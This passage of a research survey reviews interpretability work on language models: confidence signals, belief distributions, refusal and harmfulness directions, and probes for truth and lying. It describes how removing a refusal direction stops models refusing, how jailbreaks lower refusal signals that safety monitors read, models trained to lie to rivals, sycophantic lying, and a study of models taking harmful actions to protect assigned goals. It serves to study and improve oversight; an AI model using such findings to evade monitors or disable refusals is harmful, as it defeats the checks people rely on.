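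Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that when a wrong answer draws on associations the model has learned about the subject, the model's activations largely overlap with those for correct answers. Only errors without such associations form a distinct cluster. A probe would therefore miss the errors that come from learned associations, because it detects whether the model is recalling something rather than whether the answer is true.

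### How a model produces its stated confidence

Two studies from March 2026 examined the confidence that models express in words. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model assesses its answer only when someone asks for a rating, or does so as it finishes the answer and stores the result. They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

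A token's activation can't depend on later tokens, so the activation at the line break can't reflect the request for a rating, which comes afterward. Adding a high-confidence vector at the line break still raised the rating, and adding a low-confidence vector lowered it, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

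Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break activations between questions to test whether the effect came from information about the answer's content. Moving an activation from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence case lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than the change caused by swapping activations between cases with similar confidence.

They then traced the route by blocking attention between tokens. Preventing the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, the same as a control. In a shorter prompt, preventing the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21 percent of ratings. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer at earlier layers changed about 20 percent. The model therefore seems to gather information from the answer, store it at the line break and retrieve it when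 writing the rating. With the original prompt, blocking the route from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information could also pass through the hundred or more tokens in between.

The stored signal contains information beyond the output probability. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence, while the line-break activation explained 38 percent. But stated confidence was still a worse guide to correctness than the answer's average log-probability, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

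Stated confidence may be more closely related to what a model does next than to whether its answer is correct. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a further experiment by Kumaran in which models answered, rated their confidence and then chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness. In the paper's own dialogues with Qwen2.5 7B, the output of a probe for correctness tracked whichever answer the model kept after the user replied. A signal that looks like correctness in a single exchange may therefore partly reflect the model's commitment to an answer.

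Miao and Ungar compared stated confidence with accuracy in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked only for a solution, another only for a confidence rating, and a third for both. They fitted one linear probe to predict accuracy from activations on the first prompt, and another to predict stated confidence from activations on the second. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the two probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Ten-dimensional subspaces for the two quantities were also nearly as far apart as random subspaces.

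How separate confidence and correctness look depends on the method. When Miao and Ungar used differences of means instead of probes, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 under the confidence-only prompt. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so the two are clearly but only partly aligned. Unlike differences of means, probes adjust for scatter in the activations, so their directions can be perpendicular even when the averages shift in similar directions.

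Under the prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine between the differences of means fell to −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem disrupts the rating. Their design doesn't establish that cause, because the combined prompt asks for the rating first and they recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem could have caused the drop instead.

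Steering along a straight confidence direction worked well in the experiments. The table shows the average stated confidence, in percent, on mathematics problems. A strength of 0.5 means adding a vector half as long as an average activation.

| Model | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 85.8 |
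| Mistral 7B | 23.1 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 88.6 | 99.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3 | 35.7 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 92.5 |

Stated confidence never falls as the strength increases, but equal steps have unequal effects. In Mistral, one step changes nothing and the next adds 24 points. A developer therefore can't assume that doubling the strength doubles the change. The unequal effects don't show that the underlying path is curved, because they could also arise from the scale ending at 0 and 100 and from models giving certain numbers more often than others.

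To correct for the uneven steps, Miao and Ungar fitted a curve relating steering strength to average stated confidence. They then used the curve in reverse to find the strength needed, on each question, to make the model's stated confidence match the accuracy their probe predicted. On mathematics problems this reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 35.1 to 3.3 points in Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The improvement depends on the probe, because steering only makes the model state the probe's estimate. A developer with access to the activations could show users that estimate directly.

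The confidence direction also transferred better than the correctness directions. A vector computed from mathematics problems raised and lowered stated confidence on three other datasets, although the effect in Qwen was small. A model may therefore have a general direction for how sure it sounds and dataset-specific directions for whether it is right. Neither study establishes the shape of the representation of stated confidence, because their steering vectors come only from contrasting high with low ratings.

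### Beliefs spread over many values

The clearest evidence of curvature comes from belief distributions. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers, such as "533, 460, 689", drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution behind the list, so the model had inferred both the mean and the standard deviation, or spread. Its tokenizer has one token for each number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could read the whole belief distribution from a single prediction.

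When the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve. When the spread varied from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500, they traced a second smooth curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Linear probes, one for each of nine means, identified the mean with 87 percent accuracy at the first layer and 99 percent at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked only on nearby means, as we would expect if the direction of change turns along the curve.

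To test steering, they took activations for a mean of 300 and added half of the difference-of-means vector from 300 to 700, aiming for 500. The mean of the output moved to 500, but the distribution became much wider. When they moved the activation along a spline through the intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100. A developer who used the straight vector to change a model's estimate would also unintentionally have made the model less certain.

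The widening isn't inevitable, however. Sarfati and colleagues describe this steering at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and a linear map remain before the model's raw scores. If we ignore the normalisation, the score for each number halfway along the straight path is the average of its scores at the two ends. For exact normal distributions with a spread of 100, the average for the number n is

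−½[(n − 300)² + (n − 700)²] / 20,000 = −(n − 500)² / 20,000 − 2.

Scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes the constant −2 and leaves a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a spread of exactly 100. The straight path would therefore have worked perfectly.

The real model must depart from this ideal, and the tails of the distribution are a likely place. Suppose the model never gives any number less than 0.7 percent of the probability of the most likely one. The distributions at the two ends still look almost normal, with spreads of about 110, but the one halfway between them has a spread of about 220. Numbers near 300 and 700 stay plausible there because each is very unlikely at only one end, and the floor limits how much that lowers their probability halfway. (The normalisation would usually narrow the distribution instead.) If this explanation is right, the damage from straight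 steering depends on how the model treats improbable values, which could differ for another quantity.

Straight steering moves the activation off the curve for a spread of 100, but perhaps into a region that ordinary inputs also reach. In another experiment, the numbers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through the list. The model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread first grew and then took about 300 tokens to return to the true value. So even without steering, the model passed through a period of high uncertainty as it moved from one mean to the other.

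Sarfati and colleagues also found that they couldn't reconstruct activations for other combinations of mean and spread by adding the two curves. Composition as addition, the first part of Olah's formulation of linearity, therefore fails for mean and spread. A path fitted at one spread may also be wrong at another.

An independent replication with the same model reproduced the two curves, the widening under straight steering and the failure of addition. Even with the original code, it couldn't reproduce the figures for how well probes at intermediate means could be interpolated from their neighbours. A reported drop in the dimensionality of the probes at the last layer also disappeared when the replication trained them with a different algorithm. The steering result is thus better established than the detailed geometry of the probes.

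In the closest result from a larger model, Wurgaft and colleagues found a stack of weekday rings in Llama 3.1 70B, with each ring corresponding to a different level of uncertainty. Steering around each of three rings moved the answer through the days in order, while the output became less certain from one ring to the next. Uncertainty was again partly separable from the value, and following a ring could change the day while largely preserving the level of uncertainty.

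In both experiments, the model is about to output a quantity as a single token, and the possible values have a natural order and a known correct distribution. Most questions that matter for safety have neither the order nor the known distribution. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" have no midpoint, so a model's uncertainty between them has no mean or spread. A test closer to these questions would use estimates that a model forms from ordinary prose, such as the likely cost of an accident given several conflicting reports. Researchers could vary the reports' average and their disagreement separately, and check whether steering the estimate along a straight line also changes how certain the model's answer is.

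## Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Almost any set of prompts that varies in harmfulness therefore also varies in whether the model refuses, and a direction computed from such prompts could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Researchers have found ways to separate the two, but nearly all of their work concerns different kinds of harm and provides little evidence about how models represent degrees of harm.

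### The refusal direction

The best-known result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, measured at the template tokens that follow the user's text. A single vector per model controlled refusal. Removing it mostly stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse even harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga.

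This is strong evidence that one straight direction can control a behaviour. However, the study compared only two groups of prompts and scored each reply as a refusal or not, so it provides no evidence about the shape of a graded quantity. It also leaves open what the direction represents, because the same vector runs from harmless to harmful and from answering to refusing.

### Telling harmfulness from refusal

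In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two using the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests it accepts and harmless requests it refuses. They located one cluster of activations for harmful requests the model refused and another for harmless requests it accepted, then checked which cluster the activations for the mistakes were closer to.

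Whether requests grouped by harmfulness or by the model's behaviour depended on the token. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests that the model accepted tended to lie closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused tended to lie closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the whole prompt, only a few template tokens later, the same requests lay closer to the cluster that matched the model's behaviour.

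To get causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm. The model could answer only "Certainly" or "No". On harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it doesn't quite establish this conclusion, because a vector that promotes negative replies could keep the answer at "No" whatever the model's judgement.

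The effect of the harmfulness direction has been harder to reproduce in some models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that the same kind of test flipped 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first attempt flipped 23 percent, but a rerun with matched vector lengths and a random direction for comparison flipped none.

The angle between the harm and refusal directions also varies with where and how researchers compute them. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the two are most similar around layer 12 and move apart in the late layers, with a similar structure in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the harm direction in a multilingual model with the change in activations that accompanies refusal, and found a cosine within 0.10 of zero at every layer. In GPT-OSS 20B, Reblitz-Richardson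 reports a cosine of 0.98 at the end of the user's instruction, 0.49 during the model's written reasoning, and 0.16 between the harm direction at the instruction and a refusal direction further on. The 0.98 is nearly guaranteed, because at that token both directions come from overlapping sets of prompts.

### Why refusal is a poor gauge of harm

A monitor that reads the refusal direction measures whether the model is about to refuse. Its score drops when a prompt gets the model to answer, even if the request is as harmful as before. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. The score also rises on harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Because the model either refuses or answers, scores may cluster at the two ends of the scale even if harmfulness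 itself varies smoothly.

In some models, refusal barely depends on the severity of the request. Reblitz-Richardson wrote five similarly worded requests of increasing severity, from setting up a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. Olmo 3 7B refused only about 17 percent of requests at the most severe level.

The same study tested how much of its moral knowledge a model uses when it refuses a request. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched requests in Olmo 3 7B, but only along directions that encode moral content, and gradually increased the number of directions. The table gives the effect of each restricted swap as a percentage of the full swap's effect.

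| Directions swapped | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding more moral content kept changing the model's judgement but stopped affecting refusal after three directions. The experiment used only 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap includes zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions accounted for 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgement. Researchers therefore need to check how well refusal tracks harm in each model.

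A harmfulness direction is a better gauge, but it can also respond to how a request is worded. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that in Gemma 4 31B, the reading along this direction rises as a request's wording becomes blunter, even when the intent stays the same. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that probes for harmful requests keep their accuracy on later versions of a model, but a direction that carries over reliably can still respond to both harm and wording.

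### How many directions harm takes up

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons, on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how many dimensions the 55 probe directions span. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the probe directions' combined squared length.

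If the 55 directions are equally long and every pair has the same cosine c, the largest component accounts for a share of (1 + 54c)/55. A share of 95 percent then requires a cosine of about 0.95, so the probes must all point in almost the same direction.

Part of this agreement may come from the comparison prompts. Shah and colleagues used ten prompts for each kind of harm and ten everyday instructions as the harmless baseline, so any difference between the two sources, such as format or vocabulary, can enter all 55 directions. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and its own part of length r, which is perpendicular to the shared part and to the other directions' own parts. The cosine between two directions is then 1/(1 + r²), which is 0.95 when r is 0.23 and 0.5 when r is 1. A large difference between the two sources can therefore make distinct kinds of harm look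 nearly identical. The probes also averaged only 65 percent accuracy on new datasets, compared with 90 percent on held-out prompts from the original datasets.

Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and could still train an accurate second probe on what remained. They take this as a sign that each kind of harm has further structure. But a direction fitted to so few prompts may miss part of the difference between the two averages, and the second probe could be picking up the rest.

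Other studies found less similar directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed one direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Some categories cover unsafe requests, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others cover requests that are too vague to answer, requests that need abilities the model lacks, and harmless requests that it refuses by mistake. In Gemma 2 9B, cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information or abilities. If all 11 directions had pairwise cosines of 0.5, capturing 95 percent of their total squared length would take ten components, whereas Shah and colleagues needed only one.

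Most of those 11 categories shared one pool of harmless prompts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) instead paired each sentence with its own neutral counterpart of similar length, structure and topic. It did this for six kinds of moral content, including care, fairness and loyalty. In a small Olmo 2 model, the average cosine between the six directions was only 0.26. The average was 0.013 for non-moral concepts treated in the same way, so the moral directions do share something.

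| Directions for | Compared with | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 55 kinds of harm | A few everyday instructions | About 0.95 (implied) |
| 11 kinds of refusal | Mostly one shared pool of harmless prompts | 0.4–0.6 |
| 6 kinds of moral content | A matched neutral sentence for each example | 0.26 |

Across the three studies, the directions are less similar when the comparison text is better matched. This is only suggestive, because the studies also used different models and concepts, and noise in the estimates lowers cosines. Still, a study that compares harmful prompts with unrelated harmless ones is not a reliable way to count harm dimensions.

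### Many directions with one effect

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by their effect on the model's output rather than by averaging activations. They found whole regions in which every direction controls refusal, and called them concept cones. A cone consists of all the sums

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular directions and the weights λ are zero or positive, but not all zero. Models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families all had cones of up to five dimensions, although the directions in them became less dependable as the number of dimensions grew.

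A refusal cone describes how certain vectors affect a model when added or removed, and the model's ordinary activations may lie elsewhere. Suppose that later layers produce a refusal whenever a single score w·x is high enough. Adding any vector v with w·v > 0 raises that score, so half of all directions would promote refusal even though refusal depends on only one. Wollschläger and colleagues also required that removing a direction weaken refusal without disturbing harmless answers. Five perpendicular directions can't all be close to w, because their squared cosines with it add up to at most 1. If each passes both tests alone, that is some evidence that refusal depends on several directions.

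Wollschläger and colleagues also found that removing one of two perpendicular directions can change how strongly the other appears in later layers. A cosine near zero at one layer, as reported for harmfulness and refusal, therefore doesn't show that two properties stay separate throughout the model. When the researchers searched for directions that leave each other unchanged at every layer, they still found several.

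Joad and colleagues offer an explanation for why one direction was enough for Arditi and colleagues, even though refusal has many. They steered three models along each of their 11 directions and tested them on 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal. Every direction produced nearly the same trade-off, in which refusals of harmless prompts rose together with refusals of harmful ones. At the steering strength they report for Gemma 2 9B, the model refused 92 to 100 percent of the prompts that called for refusal and 93 to 100 percent of those that didn't.

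Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues describe the same trade-off at lower strengths, where the directions for vague or impossible requests took effect only slightly more gradually. This is unsurprising given the cosines. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, moving 2 units along one also moves the activation 1 unit along the other, so strong steering in either direction affects whatever they share.

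The manner of refusing did vary with the direction. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person led the model to stress that it isn't human, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Sparse autoencoders showed a similar pattern, with a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and many other features specific to one subject or style. Removing one category's direction often left other kinds of refusal in place, so refusal has more internal structure than steering reveals.

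### Kinds of harm and degrees of harm

Studies that count directions almost always compare kinds of harm, such as fraud and violence, rather than degrees of harm, such as a small fraud and a large one. The number of directions doesn't show whether degrees of harm lie on a straight line.

The number of dimensions in a harm subspace doesn't show whether severity is represented along a straight line or a curve. If the severity of fraud runs along (1, 0) and the severity of violence along (0, 1), the subspace has two dimensions, although both scales are straight. If all 55 kinds of harm instead follow the same half-circle from harmless to severe, with the same mix of mild and severe examples, then the arrows from the harmless average to the 55 harmful averages coincide. They span a subspace with one dimension, although severity is strongly curved.

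An exploratory project on Olmo 3 7B comes closer to measuring shape. It tracked seven kinds of harm across 39 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. At each checkpoint, it drew a line from the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful prompts of all kinds, then plotted how far each kind's average lay along the line and how far away from it. A kind whose own direction had a cosine of 0.9 with the line would lie 0.48 units away from the line for every unit along it. At a cosine of 0.5, it would lie 1.73 units away.

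Violence and non-violent crime stayed closely aligned with the general line, and financial and drug crime often did too. Discrimination was less aligned, and privacy violations were the clearest outlier. This pattern formed within the first few thousand training steps and then changed little, except that privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the line when the model learned to follow instructions.

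The seven kinds have no natural order, so these deviations are not evidence of a curve. A kind that lies further along the line is also not necessarily more severe. The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts well even in the untrained model, so differences in wording must account for some of the geometry.

The plot suggests one way a dataset could produce a false curve. If the mildest examples are harmless, the moderate ones are mostly privacy violations and the most severe are mostly violence, the averages at each severity level will leave the general line and then return towards it. A researcher could mistake this for a curved severity scale even if every kind of harm had a straight one.

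### Testing the shape of severity

No published study seems to have tested whether degrees of harm follow a line or a curve in a model's activations. Reblitz-Richardson's five-step ladder comes close, but its reported uses are measuring refusal rates and building directions for a control experiment. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) sorts 18 harms into six categories with three levels of severity each. It adds four reference outcomes, from a ten-minute wait for an online service to a hundred deaths, and estimates a scale from the model's comparisons between harms. This scale describes the model's choices but doesn't show what shape the underlying activations take.

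A researcher would first have to decide what "more harmful" means. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades model responses on four levels that combine severity with likelihood. A response gets the highest grade if the worst-case harm is severe, or if a moderate harm is very likely. A model might represent severity and likelihood separately, as Sarfati and colleagues found separate curves for the mean and the spread of a list of numbers. The four grades could then trace a bent path across a surface, even if severity and likelihood each vary along a straight line.

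Suitable prompts already exist in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to rewrite each of 5,692 requests at 11 levels of harm, from fully benign to unambiguously harmful. 100 people each rated the same 150 of these prompts from 0 to 100. The intended levels had a rank correlation of 0.59 with these ratings, so they are a useful but rough guide. The experiment would need new ratings for complete sets of 11, because the 150 rated prompts include at most two versions of any one request and only one or two prompts at each end of the scale.

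Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) offer a second source in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They combined ten kinds of rating into one continuous score for 50,070 social media comments, from supportive to genocidal. They designed the score so that equal differences in score represent equal differences in hatefulness, so it could be used to test spacing as well as order. However, the dataset covers only one kind of harm, hate speech, and the comments weren't written as matched versions of one another.

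For the main experiment, a researcher with complete sets of matched requests could word each severity level both bluntly and indirectly, so that bluntness doesn't rise with severity. Likelihood also needs to vary independently. The researcher would record activations at the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness represented, and at the end of the prompt, where they found refusal. Subtracting each set's average activation, as Gupta and colleagues did for weekdays, removes most of the effect of topic.

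The next step is to compare a straight line and a smooth curve on held-out levels. Repeating the test on kinds of harm left out of the fit would show whether different kinds of harm share one scale. Having eleven levels also makes the relabelling test powerful, because they can be arranged in almost 20 million distinct orders.

A straight line through the centroids would still not prove that the model represents degrees of harm. Suppose the model has only two states, with activation a for harmless requests and b for harmful ones, and a request at level v puts it in the harmful state with probability p(v). The centroid for that level is

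(1 − p(v))·a + p(v)·b

which lies exactly on the straight segment from a to b. The centroids would form a perfect line in a model that has no scale of severity at all. Individual activations would expose the difference, because they would gather at the two ends instead of spreading out along the line.

The middle of the scale also needs particular care because Li and colleagues found that people disagreed most about prompts at intermediate to high levels of harm. A middling activation could reflect uncertainty rather than moderate harm. Comparing requests that everyone considers moderately harmful with requests whose harmfulness is disputed would help separate the two. If the two groups' activations fall in different regions, a single harm score can't represent both. The representation could also change between the two tokens, from a graded scale at the end of the request to two clusters,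 one for answering and one for refusing, by the end of the prompt.

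## Honesty and truthfulness

An honesty probe could be detecting at least three different things: whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, and whether it misleads someone. For example, the statement "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital believes the statement and is simply mistaken. A model that normally answers "Canberra" but says "Sydney" to a user who insists on it is contradicting its belief. It also contradicts its belief when it writes the line for an ignorant character in a play, but then it isn't misleading anyone. True statements can mislead too, as when a seller says that a car passed its inspection but omits that this was three years ago.

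Truth is easier to check than belief or intent to mislead. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie, and counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Intent to mislead is harder to establish, so researchers usually infer it from the situation, such as an instruction to deceive or a reward for doing so.

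### How a probe learns the wrong property

In ordinary honest text, the true answer is usually also the answer the model believes and the one the task calls for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe fitted only on such text can fail. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore identical with allies and opposite with rivals, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe trained only on ally cases would have the same labels. On rival cases, a probe that follows the prescribed answer ranks the true bits backwards, and its AUCs for the two labels add up to exactly 1.

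Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on this game until it lied to every rival in the test. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 on rival conversations, but a probe fitted on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore still readable, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide it. The second probe had about twice as many examples and may have read a copy of the bit kept from the prompt.

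Good accuracy on honest examples doesn't show which label a probe follows. In a version of the game with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfect on held-out ally conversations under one system prompt. On conversations with rivals, the probe fitted under that prompt had an AUC of 0.080, while the one fitted under a different prompt had an AUC of 0.986.

### The truth direction and negated sentences

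Early work on lie detection looked for a single truth direction. It ran into trouble when Levinstein and Herrmann found that a classifier trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by modelling each activation as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The second direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones. The product τp has a simple meaning: it says whether the claim would be true without the "not".

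If we ignore the topic average and let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2), a difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative sentences points along (1, 2).

| Sentence | Truth | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Spain | False | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | True | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 3 |

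The probe gets both negated sentences wrong, although the first coordinate alone would classify all four sentences correctly. When t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the probe's score for a true negated sentence is ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖², so it fails on negation only if t_P is longer than t_G.

Whether the general truth direction, t_G, or the polarity-sensitive one, t_P, explains more of the truth-related variance depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 percent and t_G about 10 percent. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences had an AUC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, the two directions explained about a third each. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and the same probe handled negation well. Poulis and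 colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage. Perhaps the early layers represent whether two terms go together, such as Paris and France, and later layers account for the negation.

Bürger and colleagues had good evidence for two dimensions at the layer they chose. The first two principal components of the averaged activations had cosines of 0.87 and 0.93 with t_G and t_P, and adding sentences with "and" or "or" didn't produce a third large component. Their lie detector combined t_G with a separate direction for whether a sentence is negated. It was 95 percent accurate on clear-cut lies and truthful replies that LLaMA3 8B produced in role-play scenarios, compared with 79 percent for ordinary logistic regression.

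The four activations in the example are the corners of a rectangle, and one straight direction still separates true sentences from false ones, so these two dimensions don't make truth curved. Steering is harder, because the arrow from false to true is (2, 4) for affirmative sentences and (2, −4) for negated ones. Adding only the general part, (2, 0), to the activation for "Paris is not in France" gives (1, 2), the activation for "Paris is in France".

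A theoretical result in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests how a straight boundary between true and false sequences could arise. In the paper's simplified transformer, an internal vector is shorter after a true sequence than after a false one. A linear probe can separate the two in the model's output only if the model includes layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size.

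### General and specific truth directions

Negation is only one way for a truth probe to fail. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes carry over between different kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. Their true and false statements covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They also built two datasets of lies:

- For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. A lie was a case where the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert.
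- For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then violated the user's expectation, so they counted it as the lie.

Linear probes had AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on and transferred well among the five kinds of truth. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Its AUC on both kinds of lying was only about 0.55. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

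The AUC of 0.55 on the expectation-inverted dataset is hard to interpret. A probe for literal truth should have an AUC near 0, because the "lies" in this dataset are all true, while a probe for honesty in the researchers' sense should have an AUC near 1. It is also debatable whether a model that ignores an instruction to be dishonest is lying. The sycophancy result matters more for safety, because there the model contradicts an answer it gave without pressure.

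A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as the best individual probes. Ying and colleagues therefore propose that truth directions form a spectrum, from general ones that work in every domain to specific ones that work in only one. To find the general ones, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on a scenario about hiding insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that were accurate in one domain and near chance elsewhere.

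However, a direction that works in every domain may not correspond to any general notion of truth in the model. Suppose true and false definitions differ only along (1, 0), and honest and sycophantic answers differ only along (0, 1). The direction (1, 1) separates both pairs, even though the two differences are orthogonal.

Ying and colleagues suggest this may explain their steering results in a smaller Llama model. On factual questions, domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the ratio of the two probabilities by 5 to 7 percent. The test also used only factual questions, which favoured directions that came from factual data.

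They could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer, using a modified cosine between the probe's weights w_A and the weights w_B of a probe trained on the test domain:

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, and the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This correlation predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The high R² is less surprising than it looks, because the second probe is nearly perfect on its own domain, so any probe whose scores agree with it must also do well. The result still shows that an ordinary cosine near zero is weak evidence that two probes measure different things. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, and two probes can agree along those directions while differing along all the others.

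Training a model as a chat assistant seems to separate sycophantic lying from other falsehoods in the model's representations. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat version. Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only with more strongly regularised probes.

Different directions can come from the same parts of a model. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared attention heads in twelve open models. In the median model, 67 percent of the heads that mattered most for sycophancy were also among the most important for telling true statements from false ones. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent but hardly changed factual accuracy. Pandey concludes that the models detect the error and agree anyway. Agreement on matters of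 opinion also involved overlapping heads, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Two kinds of lie may therefore rely on many of the same heads even when a probe trained on one fails on the other.

### Regions of honest and deceptive answers

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, describe honesty in terms of regions instead of directions. They gave models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a colleague's work when correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise. The model chose between an honest and a deceptive option, so the study measures what models recommend, which may differ from how often they lie themselves. Models favoured honesty about 80 percent of the time when they had to answer immediately, and reasoning first usually raised that rate.

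Deceptive recommendations also flipped more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled a new answer or added random noise to the activations. Yuan and colleagues hypothesise that deceptive answers occupy smaller regions of activation space, so that small disturbances push the model out of them.

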